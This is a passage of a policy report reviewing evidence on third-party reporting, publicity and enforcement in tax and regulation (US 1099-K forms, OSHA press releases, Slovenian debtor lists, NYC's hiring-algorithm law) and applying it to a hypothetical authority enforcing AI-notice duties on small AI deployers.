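American shops sell mostly to consumers and pay no VAT, so they leave no such trail. In 2011 the US government began to create one by requiring companies that process card payments to send the IRS a new form, the 1099-K, with each business's total card receipts for the year. Payment networks such as PayPal had to send the form only for businesses with more than $20,000 in receipts and more than 200 transactions.

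In *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?*, Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017) examined the tax returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. About 1 million of the 23 million received a form reporting their card sales. Their total declared profit didn't jump when the forms arrived, and the overall effect seems to have been small.

The form should matter most to a firm that had been declaring less than its card receipts. It has a strong reason to raise its declared receipts to the figure on the form, because a lower figure would contradict a document the IRS already has, but no reason to go much further. About 10 per cent of the firms that received forms declared receipts within 5 per cent of that figure. Slemrod and colleagues focused on this group. Among those already declaring business income, declared receipts rose by up to 24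 per cent. But declared expenses, which no third party reports, rose by up to 13 per cent, mostly under "Other expenses".

For example, a shop takes in $100,000 a year and spends $50,000, so it owes tax on $50,000 of profit. It declares receipts of $50,000 and expenses of $40,000, because it judges that $10,000 is the lowest profit it can declare without attracting an audit. Then its card processor reports receipts of $70,000. The shop raises its declared receipts to $70,000 and its declared expenses to $60,000. Its declared receipts now match the processor's report, but it still declares a profit of $10,000 and pays no more tax.

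In this example, the offset is complete because the chance of an audit depends only on declared profit. If large expenses also looked suspicious, the shop would offset only part of the increase. Some of the extra expenses may have been genuine, since a firm that hides sales may also leave out the costs of those sales.

The IRS didn't choose at random who received a form, and Slemrod and colleagues had to identify the affected firms from what those firms declared afterwards. They ran the same comparisons for earlier years, when the form didn't exist, and found differences much smaller than the effects they attribute to the form.

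Taxis provide a second test, because many American cities required drivers to install card readers, in different years and for reasons unrelated to tax. In *Taxpayer Responses to Third-Party Income Reporting*, Adhikari, Alm and colleagues compared taxi businesses in the 100 largest cities from 2006 to 2014. Where card readers were compulsory and the new form was in force, declared receipts rose by about 16 per cent and declared expenses by about 20 per cent. The results are preliminary, and some of the rise in receipts may have come from extra passengers attracted by the card readers.

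Companies in Ecuador responded in the same way. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied what happened when the tax authority told companies that their declared revenue was below what third parties had reported. Companies raised their declared revenue, matching the third-party figure exactly when the notice gave one. They also raised their declared costs by nearly as much, so the authority collected little extra tax.

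In all three cases, firms corrected the line that third parties had reported and moved their evasion to a line that third-party reports didn't cover. An AI authority that received reports only on whether agents display an AI notice should expect more notices, but it shouldn't infer that the agents treat customers any better.

The American forms had another effect that may be more useful to an AI authority, whose first difficulty is finding the firms. Slemrod and colleagues estimate that the form prompted up to 30 per cent of the taxpayers in the affected group to declare business income for the first time. Payment companies knew about these businesses before the IRS did. A report can therefore help an authority find a firm even if it doesn't change how the firm behaves.

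### Telling firms what the authority knows

The Chilean letters told firms that the tax authority might look for irregularities, whereas the Ugandan letters that Almunia and colleagues studied listed the particular sales on which the buyer and the seller disagreed. The Ugandan authority could do this because it already had both sides' VAT records.

Firms corrected nearly a quarter of these discrepancies, a large effect for a letter that the authority could write from its own data. They left the rest uncorrected even though the letters named the exact sale. Some of these may have been honest bookkeeping differences that the firms saw no need to fix, and others presumably belonged to firms that didn't expect the authority to follow up.

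The Chilean tax authority also used records it already had, mostly from large firms, firms with electronic accounts and earlier audits. Every year it wrote to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers with the largest discrepancies and held back their refunds until they explained or corrected the discrepancies. Holding back a refund costs an authority far less than an audit and gives the taxpayer a reason to reply.

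### Giving customers and platforms a role

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to improve the paper trail where it is usually missing, at the sale to the consumer. Shoppers who asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number on it got back part of the shop's tax and were entered in lotteries. They could check online whether the shop had sent the receipt to the state, and complain if it hadn't. Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, found that the program led retailers to declare considerably more sales. They also declared more expenses, but the state still gained revenue after paying for the rewards.

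A shop could have offered customers a discount to go without a receipt, but it would have had to make that deal with hundreds of people, any of whom could report it. Large employers face the same difficulty in hiding wages. The scheme also relied on every shop having a tax number to print on its receipts. A person chatting with an unlabelled AI agent may not know which company runs it, so even a generous reward might produce complaints that an authority couldn't trace to a company.

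Online platforms can solve the identity problem more directly. Since 2023, EU rules known as DAC7 have required platforms that connect sellers with buyers to collect each seller's name and tax number and report the seller's earnings each year. The rules cover goods, personal services, and property and vehicle rentals. If a seller still hasn't supplied the details after two reminders, the platform must close the account or withhold the seller's money. This gives sellers an immediate reason to identify themselves, without any action by the tax authority.

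It is hard to measure how much DAC7 has changed what sellers declare, because the duty began across the whole Union at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. The American form gives some indirect evidence. Slemrod and colleagues found no sign that firms kept their PayPal receipts just below the reporting threshold, which suggests that small businesses couldn't or didn't bother to avoid the reports. Even a perfect report of a seller's earnings wouldn't show the seller's expenses, so sellers under DAC7 could still offset higher declared income by claiming higher expenses, as they did in the United States and Ecuador.

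### Reporters with a reason to hide the truth

A third party can also help the firm hide the facts. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's theory predicts this for small employers. *Limits to Third-Party Reporting* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2021) tested for it using random audits of Norwegian firms and found evidence that employers and employees were evading tax together. Norway has a capable tax authority and detailed wage reporting, so the problem isn't confined to countries with weak tax authorities.

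The Norwegian result also casts some doubt on the 1 per cent figure in the IRS table. If an employer and a worker both leave out a cash payment, the employer's form matches the worker's return, and an auditor who relies on the form will find nothing wrong.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the client to one who wouldn't. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the factory's real emissions were above it.

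Duflo and colleagues changed the terms for auditors at a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It does show that auditors can produce good or bad information depending on who pays them. An AI authority that accepted compliance certificates from consultants hired by deployers would repeat the arrangement that produced bad information. Random repeat checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, because a regulator can do them without changing who pays.

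### What makes reports work

For reporting to be useful, the reporter must first know the fact the rule is about. Employers know what they pay their workers. Card processors know a shop's card receipts but not its cash receipts or its costs, and small businesses took advantage of both gaps. Slemrod and colleagues expected the form for reporting card receipts to have limited reach because firms that evade tax by selling mostly for cash have few card receipts to report.

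The reporter must also have nothing to gain from hiding the fact. A business buyer under VAT has a reason to report the sale because it loses money if the sale goes unrecorded, and this is probably the strongest arrangement in any of the studies. A bank has little to gain either way. A small employer may gain from keeping quiet, and so may an auditor whose next contract depends on the result.

The evidence for using only a few reporters is weaker, since none of these studies varied the number. The argument is mainly that an authority has to check that reporters do their job, and it can watch a dozen payment companies more easily than 10,000 shops. São Paulo's scheme worked with very large numbers of shoppers, but the state paid them to take part and had electronic receipts to compare with their complaints. Without payments and receipts, a large number of occasional reporters will probably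 send in very little.

A report is useful only if the authority can tie it to an identifiable firm, and an AI authority has no equivalent of a taxpayer number for an agent. When the United States began to require a Social Security number for each dependant on a tax return, about 7 million claims disappeared, according to research that Slemrod and colleagues cite. Most of those claims had been fraudulent, and people stopped making them without any audits. By contrast, Slemrod and colleagues set aside 2.9 million of the 10.3 million card-sales forms for 2011, partly because of duplicates and invalid taxpayer numbers.

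Finally, the authority has to compare the reports with what firms declare, and act on what it finds. The comparison doesn't have to be automatic. Chilean firms behaved as if an auditor might check their handwritten books, but they did so because the tax authority had a reputation for being effective, which a new AI authority lacks. Firms will eventually notice if nobody compares the reports with anything.

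In the running example, suppose that 3,600 of the 10,000 deployers are breaching a duty that takes a full inspection to check, and that the authority can do 300 inspections. If reports pointed inspectors only to firms in breach, and inspectors always confirmed the breach, each offending firm would have an 8.3 per cent chance of detection (300 in 3,600), compared with 2.1 per cent without reports. The typical deployer, with €50,000 to lose, would then face an expected loss of about €4,170, still less than the €5,000 a year it costs to comply.

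If only 3,000 firms were in breach, the same 300 inspections would give each a 10 per cent chance of detection, just enough to make complying worthwhile. Each firm that then complied would leave more inspections for the rest, so their chance of detection would keep rising. With more than 3,000 in breach, this process wouldn't start by itself. The authority would first have to get about 600 firms to comply in some other way, such as the mailing to all deployers, which might lead about 580 to comply.

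This tipping point depends on the accuracy of the reports. If half of them were false alarms, only 150 inspections would reach a real offender, and the authority would need to get the number in breach down to 1,500 before inspections prompted by reports could bring the rest into compliance.

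## Studies of prosecutions, press releases and published names

If an authority needs several hundred more deployers to comply before its inspections have much force, it might hope that news of one case will persuade them. Prosecutors have long relied on this effect. Federal Tax Crimes (2012), a blog on tax prosecutions, explains that the US government publicises its cases to get the most from a small budget for criminal enforcement. Economists call the effect of a case on firms that only hear about it general deterrence, and the effect on the firm in the case specific deterrence.

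General deterrence is hard to measure because prosecutors pick flagrant or winnable cases, often in an industry that is already attracting attention, so other firms there may have been about to change anyway. News of a case also tends to coincide with new guidance, a new minister or more inspectors. Because the news is public, researchers can seldom find a control group that hasn't heard it.

### Criminal tax cases

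Dubin (2007), in *Criminal Investigation Enforcement Activities and Taxpayer Noncompliance*, compared American states between 1988 and 2001 to test whether people reported more tax in states and years with more audits and criminal sentences, after allowing for differences in factors such as income, unemployment and education. His model predicts that doubling the audit rate would raise $21.7 billion, and doubling the number of sentences for tax crimes and money laundering would raise $16.0 billion. About 95 per cent of either gain would come from general deterrence. Prison and probation influenced taxpayers more than fines did.

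The estimate for criminal sentences implies a very large effect per case. According to an earlier version of Dubin's paper, IRS investigators recommended 3,120 prosecutions in the 1999 fiscal year. If doubling the number of sentences meant adding about 3,000, each added sentence would have to bring in about $5 million from people who were never charged. That is possible, since the total comes to less than $160 for each American tax return. But a comparison of states can't rule out that those with many sentences differ from others in ways the model leaves out.

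The earlier version also tested whether media coverage strengthened the effect, and found only weak evidence, limited to money-laundering cases. Dubin still thought the media must play a large role, because he couldn't see how else so many people would have heard about the cases. That is a reasonable guess, but his data don't show it.

Joshua Blank and Daniel Levin collected all 782 press releases from 2003 to 2009 in which the Justice Department's tax division announced a case against a named taxpayer. TaxProf Blog's *Blank Presents Tax Enforcement Publicity Peaks April 1-15* reports that a disproportionate number came out in the weeks before 15 April, the deadline for Americans to file their returns. Blank and Levin conclude that officials deliberately try to influence people who are filling in their forms. Part of the peak may simply reflect more prosecutions, since InvestmentNews' *The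 cruelest month* (2015) reports that IRS investigations consistently lead to more of them in April than in January. The timing shows at most that officials believe publicity works. It also makes publicity's effect on taxpayers harder to isolate, because the deadline is already making people think about tax.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

An internal rule at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made a much better test possible. Each year, OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1 per cent of the 8 million workplaces they oversee. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about one inspection in a hundred led to penalties that large. OSHA kept the threshold secret, so employers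 couldn't try to stay just under it.

An employer with $41,000 in penalties has usually committed much the same violations as one with $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference in publicity to measure general deterrence. He compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of employers on either side of the threshold.

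Johnson's 2017 draft estimates how much a press release about one employer reduces violations at neighbouring employers. Regional offices followed the rule on press releases loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at the neighbours of employers above the threshold, which is 19 per cent less than the average of 2.36 at the neighbours of employers below it. If crossing the threshold affected neighbours only through press releases, each release reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per visit, which is 73 per cent of that average.

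Several checks support the result. Complaints and accidents prompt many inspections, which could distort the comparison if publicity changed who complained, but inspections that OSHA had planned showed the same effect. Johnson found no effect at false thresholds set at other penalty amounts. The effect lasted for all three years and weakened with distance, though it was still detectable between 26 and 50 kilometres away. Workplaces in other sectors didn't change at any distance. Inspections triggered by a death or by several workers going to hospital were 47 per cent less common around employers above the threshold, but such events are rare and the estimate is only just statistically significant.

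The published article equates one press release with 210 inspections, while the draft gave "at least 40". Both figures compare the press release with earlier estimates of how much an inspection improves the inspected workplace. The draft used estimates of 28 to 48 per cent fewer violations, so a press release did two to three times as much for each neighbour as an inspection. It then counted only the 20 or so neighbours per case that OSHA inspected. The American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), uses the 48 per cent figure, which makes a press release worth about one and a half inspections per neighbour. A total of 210 then implies about 140 neighbours, so the published figure presumably includes workplaces that OSHA never visited. The 210 therefore depends on how many similar firms are close enough to hear the news, and an AI authority can't simply apply it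 to its own press releases.

Johnson also looked at why neighbours improved. They did not focus on the hazards OSHA was cracking down on, as they should have if they were responding to news of the crackdown. In counties with above-average unionisation, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection, and elsewhere it had no detectable effect. Johnson thinks employers feared what their own workers would do with a story like that about them. States with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If he is right, a press release works when someone who matters to the firm can punish it for bad news. A two-person AI developer has no workforce to fear, so that pressure would have to come from its customers.

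### Fines at paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 American pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators fined mills for excess pollution only 24 times, and the average fine was $48,000. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64 per cent across the state. Mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The estimated fall in the second year was 27 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

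Fines tend to follow periods with unusually many violations, so some of the improvement after a fine might have happened anyway. Shimshack and Ward give some reason to doubt that this explains much. Unusual runs of violations at a mill faded within about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average. A harder problem is that a state that starts fining mills may be getting stricter in other ways at the same time. With 24 fines from eight authorities, the study can't fully separate the effect of a fine from the effect of stricter enforcement overall.

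Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on anyone. This is discouraging for regulators that can only issue an order for a first breach, as is generally the case for the FTC.

The mills also differed from AI deployers in that the regulator already knew about nearly every violation, from the mills' own monthly reports and about one inspection a year. A mill manager who read about a fine learned that the regulator was now willing to punish breaches it could already see. The owner of the booking firm knows that the authority probably isn't aware that her agent exists, and a fine against someone else doesn't change that.

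### Published lists of debtors

Half of the tax administrations in rich countries have the power to publish the names of people who owe tax, and most of those use it. In 2012, Slovenia began publishing a monthly online list of everyone whose tax debt exceeded €5,000 and was more than 90 days overdue. For companies, the list also gave the owners' names and addresses. The government passed the law four months before the first list appeared, so *Shaming for Tax Enforcement* (Dwenger and Treber, 2019) could separate the effect of the threat from the effect of being named.

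The threat of being named reduced tax debt more than publishing the names did. Dwenger and Treber compared taxpayers who would often have qualified for a published list of tax debtors in earlier years with those who rarely would have. Companies at risk cut their tax debt by 8.5 per cent, which brought in about €54 million, and the self-employed cut theirs by 4.5 per cent. The companies that responded most were those that sold to consumers, those that didn't export, and very small and very large ones. The first list then reduced the debts of named companies by another 3.2 per cent, worth €2.1 million, but the effect soon faded. Taxpayers who had always paid on time kept doing so, despite the worry that a long list of debtors would make honest people feel foolish. The version published in 2022 reaches the same conclusions.

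Ninety-six per cent of the debtors on the second list had also been on the first. Many of them couldn't pay, and Dwenger and Treber warn that being named can make matters worse because banks and business partners learn that the firm is in trouble. A threat to reputation, like a fine, works only on firms that have the means to comply.

An American experiment also found limits to the effect of embarrassment. Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano wrote to people who were already on public lists of tax debtors. Each letter showed ten debtors and what they owed. Some letters said that other households in the area had received one too, while others said that the recipient's household was the only one. Dwenger and Treber report that people with debts below $2,500 were more likely to pay enough to get off the list if they were told that other households had received letters, but this had no effect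 on people who owed more. Telling people how much their peers owed made no difference.

California's experience seems to contradict this. *Non-Monetary Sanctions as Tax Enforcement Tools* (Angaretis, Galle and colleagues, 2024) found that a list of the state's 500 largest debtors worked well on people with large debts. But California also threatened to suspend their licences, which gave professionals who can't work without one a reason to pay other than shame.

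Public embarrassment also does little when people can't act on the information. From 2011, the US Department of Education listed the colleges with the steepest price increases, and Baker's *Name and Shame* found no consistent effect on what those colleges charged. Students can't easily change colleges because of such a list. A booking agent's customers could switch more easily, but they might never see a list that named it.

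The timing of the Slovenian companies' response is probably the most useful detail for an AI authority. The authority could announce in January that from May it will publish the name of every deployer whose agent still lacks an AI notice. If deployers behave like the Slovenian companies, most of the benefit would come before May, and the authority would have few names left to publish. Adding a notice also costs little compared with paying off an old tax debt, so firms would rarely be listed because they couldn't afford to comply.

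### AI cases against small firms

In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases involving an "AI lawyer", a tool that could write fake reviews, and several schemes that promised people income from online shops run with AI. More cases followed. The table lists cases against smaller firms, including one from a state attorney general and one from a European data protection authority. The details of the FTC cases come from summaries by the law firms Ballard Spahr (*The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*) and Benesch, from Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2026) and from the trade site Everything-PR. The terms of the Texas settlement come from State of AI, an unsigned online tracker.

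| Firm | Authority | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | FTC | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers | Settled |
| Rytr | FTC | Its writing tool let users generate false reviews | Ban on review-writing services, 2024; FTC withdrew it in December 2025 |
| Click Profit | FTC | False promises of income from online shops | More than $20 million in judgments against the founders |
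| Workado | FTC | Claimed 98% accuracy for an AI detector that managed 53% | No fine; must notify customers and accept monitoring |
| Growth Cave | FTC | False claims about earnings | Ban on selling business opportunities, January 2026 |
| Air AI | FTC | Deceptive claims to small businesses about growth | Settled, March 2026 |
| Pieces Technologies | Texas attorney general | Misleading claims about the accuracy of software for hospitals | No fine; five years of monitoring and disclosure duties |
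| Luka (Replika) | Italian data protection authority | Handled users' data without a legal basis; no effective age checks | €5 million fine, 2025 |

The FTC has also used the courts to stop schemes before any final judgment. *FTC Launches "Operation AI Comply" to Combat Deceptive AI Claims* reports that, in one of the first cases, a New Jersey court halted an online-shop business and put it under a receiver. European regulators can't always enforce their sanctions. Several data protection authorities have fined the American face-search company Clearview AI, which denies that European law applies to it.

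The Rytr case is the closest to a small deployer's position because it concerned what users might do with a tool rather than what its seller had promised. According to *No More Rytr's Block*, a post on the legal blog Advertising Law Updates, the settlement "put businesses on notice" about misuse of their AI products. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past AI cases, and as a result the agency reopened the Rytr order and set it aside on 22 December 2025. The FTC said that the facts in the original complaint didn't show a breach of Section 5 and that the ban placed an undue burden on innovation.

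Lawyers disagree about how active the FTC still is, mostly because they are counting different cases. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the agency has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. Fleischaker (2026) reviews cases over misleading claims about AI in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* and thinks scrutiny has increased. Both can be right, because the FTC still pursues firms that exaggerate what their AI does, while the Rytr decision suggests that a firm whose AI merely could cause harm is less likely to face a case.

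There appears to be no study of whether any of these cases changed what other firms do. One would be hard to do now because the cases are few, the FTC chose them, and no register lists the firms that might have responded. A new authority could make such a study easier by staggering its publicity. It could send news of a case involving booking agents to hairdressers' trade magazines in a randomly chosen half of its regions, and to those in the other half three months later. Quick checks of agents in both halves during those three months would show whether the news had changed what firms did.

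### When other firms take notice

The workplace study suggests that news travels within a trade but hardly at all between trades. The FTC's announcements mostly reach lawyers, technology reporters and people who already follow AI regulation. A salon owner who hired a freelancer to build her agent doesn't read them, but she might see a paragraph in a hairdressing newsletter or hear about a case from her supplier. News of IRS visits seems to have spread this way, through individual tax preparers.

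For a published case to influence deployers, they must also see that it applies to them. Nearly all the American cases in the table concern advertising, such as promises of a seven-figure income or claims of 98 per cent accuracy. The booking firm's owner has made no such claims, so the reports give her no reason to check whether her agent identifies itself as an AI. A €2,000 fine against another booking firm for a missing notice would be far more relevant to her than a $20 million judgment against a get-rich-quick scheme. Shimshack and Ward similarly estimated that whether a state fined a mill at all had a large effect on violations, while a fine 1 per cent larger reduced them by only about 0.1 per cent.

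Finally, deployers have to believe that the authority can find them too. If an angry former employee reported the firm in the news, other owners may conclude that they only need to keep their own staff happy. The FTC's long campaign against unwanted telephone sales suggests that a series of cases can have little effect when offenders expect to stay hidden. The FTC has brought 175 enforcement actions against 575 companies and 449 individuals over the years, yet it still received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year (FTC testimony to Congress, 2026). There might have been even more calls without those actions, but they clearly haven't deterred everyone. An AI authority would do better to publish how it found the firm. If it announced, "We opened 800 booking agents in March and 290 had no AI notice", every owner would learn that the authority may already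 have checked her agent.

These conditions determine whether publicity could bring the several hundred firms the authority needs into compliance. In the running example, suppose the authority publicises ten cases and each reaches 200 similar deployers. At the usual breach rate, 720 of those 2,000 firms are breaking the rule. If they reacted as strongly as OSHA's employers did, about 525 would comply, nearly enough to make inspections prompted by reports effective for the rest. If the effect were a tenth as large, about 53 would comply, half as many as the authority gets from 300 random inspections. The evidence doesn't show which figure is closer. Even the smaller effect would take little extra work, because the authority has already done the inspections and only has to write about them.

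### Fairness to the firm in the news

In an exemplary prosecution, an authority picks and publicises a case mainly for its effect on others. Critics object that this uses one offender as a tool for managing the rest. A thousand deployers may have left out the same AI notice, for example, but only the one prosecuted loses customers over it. Small firms are tempting targets because they can't afford a long defence and usually settle. They also suffer more from the publicity, since a bad story about one product is a nuisance to a large company but may close a firm that has only that product.

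The usual reply is that an authority with few inspectors has to choose whom to pursue anyway, and a firm that broke a clear rule can't complain that others got away with it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that deterring others can be a good reason to have a system of punishment, but that only those who have broken the law may be punished under it. On that view, an authority may publicise a real breach, but it may not invent one or stretch the law to reach a convenient defendant.

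This reply addresses the choice of firm better than the size of the burden. For the small deployer with a turnover of €400,000, EU law caps the fine for a missing notice at €12,000, because legislators wanted small firms to survive. A national news story could ruin the same firm. An authority that relies on publicity because its fines are small partly bypasses that protection, and the fine calculation takes no account of the publicity. National Taxpayers Union's *Tax Shame Lists* raises the same concern about exposure, objecting that 19 American states still publish what it regards as private information about people who owe tax.

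Mistakes are also hard to undo. The FTC could cancel Rytr's obligations, but it couldn't erase a year of articles linking the company to fake reviews. This is a strong reason not to use a new legal theory to make an example of a firm. A missing AI notice is a better basis for doing so, because the rule is clear and anyone can check whether a firm broke it.

An authority can reduce the unfairness without giving up the benefit. It can set the fine it would have set without publicity, warn the firm before naming it, publish its criteria for picking cases, and publicize corrections as widely as accusations. It could also describe the breach without naming the firm. Whether that would still deter others depends on why publicity works. If firms respond to proof that the authority is active, as the mills seem to have done, an anonymous account should deter them almost as well. If they respond to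 fear of being named, as Johnson believes employers did, leaving out names would remove most of the effect. No one has tested named against anonymous accounts.

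## How small operators have responded to AI and data rules

Few researchers have studied small AI deployers, so the evidence so far has come from taxpayers and factories. Most of the direct evidence on digital rules comes from counts of how often researchers find a notice, a label or a privacy policy. These counts can suggest that few operators comply, but they rarely show why, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

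### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank candidates. They must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the software's results across sexes and racial groups, publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the software. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

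That autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students could spend up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 audits and 12 notices, and only 11 had published both.

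The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent to applicants by email. The researchers later wrote to the employers and learned of two more audits. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs and probably towards larger companies. Small firms without a legal department seem unlikely to have done better, but the study can't show this.

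*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search with similar results. The search took hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by early November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

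### Why a missing notice need not be a breach

The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. That means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule the other factors. Employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

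Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." An employer with no visible audit or notice may not use such software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its software. It may have emailed the notice, put the documents where nobody finds them, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law.

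The compliance rate is very uncertain. If a tenth of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, 18 audits would mean that nearly half of those users complied, but if half of the employers used it, fewer than one in ten did.

Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. US agencies often treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 such ratios that Wright and colleagues found in the published audits were below that line. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had reason to do so, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination, even though the city's law sets no limit on how biased the software may be. A discrimination case can cost much more than the city's penalty,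 which can't exceed $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that decides its own system is not high-risk will at least have to document that decision, and an authority can ask for the document. Breaches of Article 50's AI notice requirement are harder to dispute. If an inspector opens a booking agent's chat window and finds no notice, the firm has little defence except that customers obviously knew they were talking to an AI.

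### What reliance on complaints produced

DCWP mostly waits for complaints before it investigates. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints under the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective.

Part of the problem was that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring software never reached New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that a telephone operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

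Better call routing wouldn't have solved the larger problem, which is that rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. People do complain to the same agency about problems they notice right away, such as being refused a sick day. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* records 2,494 complaints in 2025 about matters such as leave and work schedules, or roughly 190 for each of the office's 13 investigators.

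The auditors also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems where DCWP had found one. These should have been the easiest cases, since the companies had at least tried to comply. DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The running example assumes that an inspector who visits a firm in breach finds the breach 70 per cent of the time. If all 17 problems were real, DCWP's reviewers caught about 6 per cent of them. At that rate, inspecting 3 per cent of deployers would give a firm in breach less than a 0.2 per cent chance of being caught in a year, instead of 2.1 per cent. Training inspectors could therefore matter as much as hiring more of them.

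DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the violations that the auditors had flagged. The agency learns about breaches almost entirely from complaints, so receiving few of them is weak evidence of compliance. Wright and colleagues write that the law doesn't let the agency investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it does.

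The agency can be much more active under other laws. In February 2026, New York City (2026) announced that it had written to more than 56,000 employers about workers' right to time off. The letters went to all city restaurants, businesses that the agency licenses and employers it had pursued before, so it already had their addresses. The law firm Littler reports that the agency also planned to compare each employer's sick leave use with national figures. For hiring software, the agency has neither a list of users nor a normal figure for comparison.

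### Custom chatbots and their privacy policies

Of the groups covered in the compliance studies, the makers of custom GPTs most closely match small deployers. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with written instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. Some use "Actions" to exchange data with an outside service, for example to make a booking. OpenAI requires these GPTs to link to a privacy policy, but it doesn't review what the policy says.

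Most makers linked to a privacy policy, but few clearly disclosed what data they collected. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found working policy links for 92 of the 109 outside domains in its sample, or 84 per cent. One of the broken links was a placeholder that the maker had never replaced. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) compared what 4,592 Actions collected with what their policies disclosed, and only 5.8 per cent clearly disclosed their data collection. Like the shops that raised their declared card sales and then their expenses, these makers supplied the link that someone checked but neglected the policy's contents, which nobody read.

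The two figures come from different samples a year apart, and a language model judged the policies in the earlier study, so the gap is only a rough guide. The unit of counting also matters. The 84 per cent counts each outside domain once, however many GPTs use it. *Do No Harm?* (2026) counted GPTs instead, and found an accessible policy for only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs with Actions it examined, or 43 per cent.

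A chatbot with poor paperwork doesn't always mistreat people's data. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) used a language model to compare the data that 1,293 GPTs collected with the purpose stated in their instructions. Only 18 seemed to collect data they didn't need. The test would miss a GPT that collects relevant data and then misuses it. And the 2024 study found several Actions that gathered passwords, which OpenAI forbids. Still, an authority that ranked these chatbots by missing documents would put many fairly harmless ones near the top.

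The 2024 study used software to collect 119,274 GPTs, without any legal powers. An authority could run the same kind of automated sweep, write to the makers of the GPTs that fail, and sweep again a few months later. The sweep would cover only what is public. It can find a dead link in seconds, but it can't show whether the maker is a company or a teenage hobbyist, and it misses an agent that a freelancer installed on a salon's own website unless someone supplies the address.

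### The first months of Article 50

Small deployers had little time to prepare for the EU's transparency duties because the Commission published its guidelines in July 2026, the month before the duties began. The law firm Reed Smith notes that many deployers had sensibly waited for the final text. The guidelines settled that AI agents are among the systems whose providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI (DLA Piper, 2026).

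The only large measurement since then concerns social media. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts classified 500 of them. The platforms had put an AI label on only 33 per cent of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes. The researchers also uploaded content from ten AI tools, with its standard machine-readable marks intact, and the platforms labelled 61 per cent of it.

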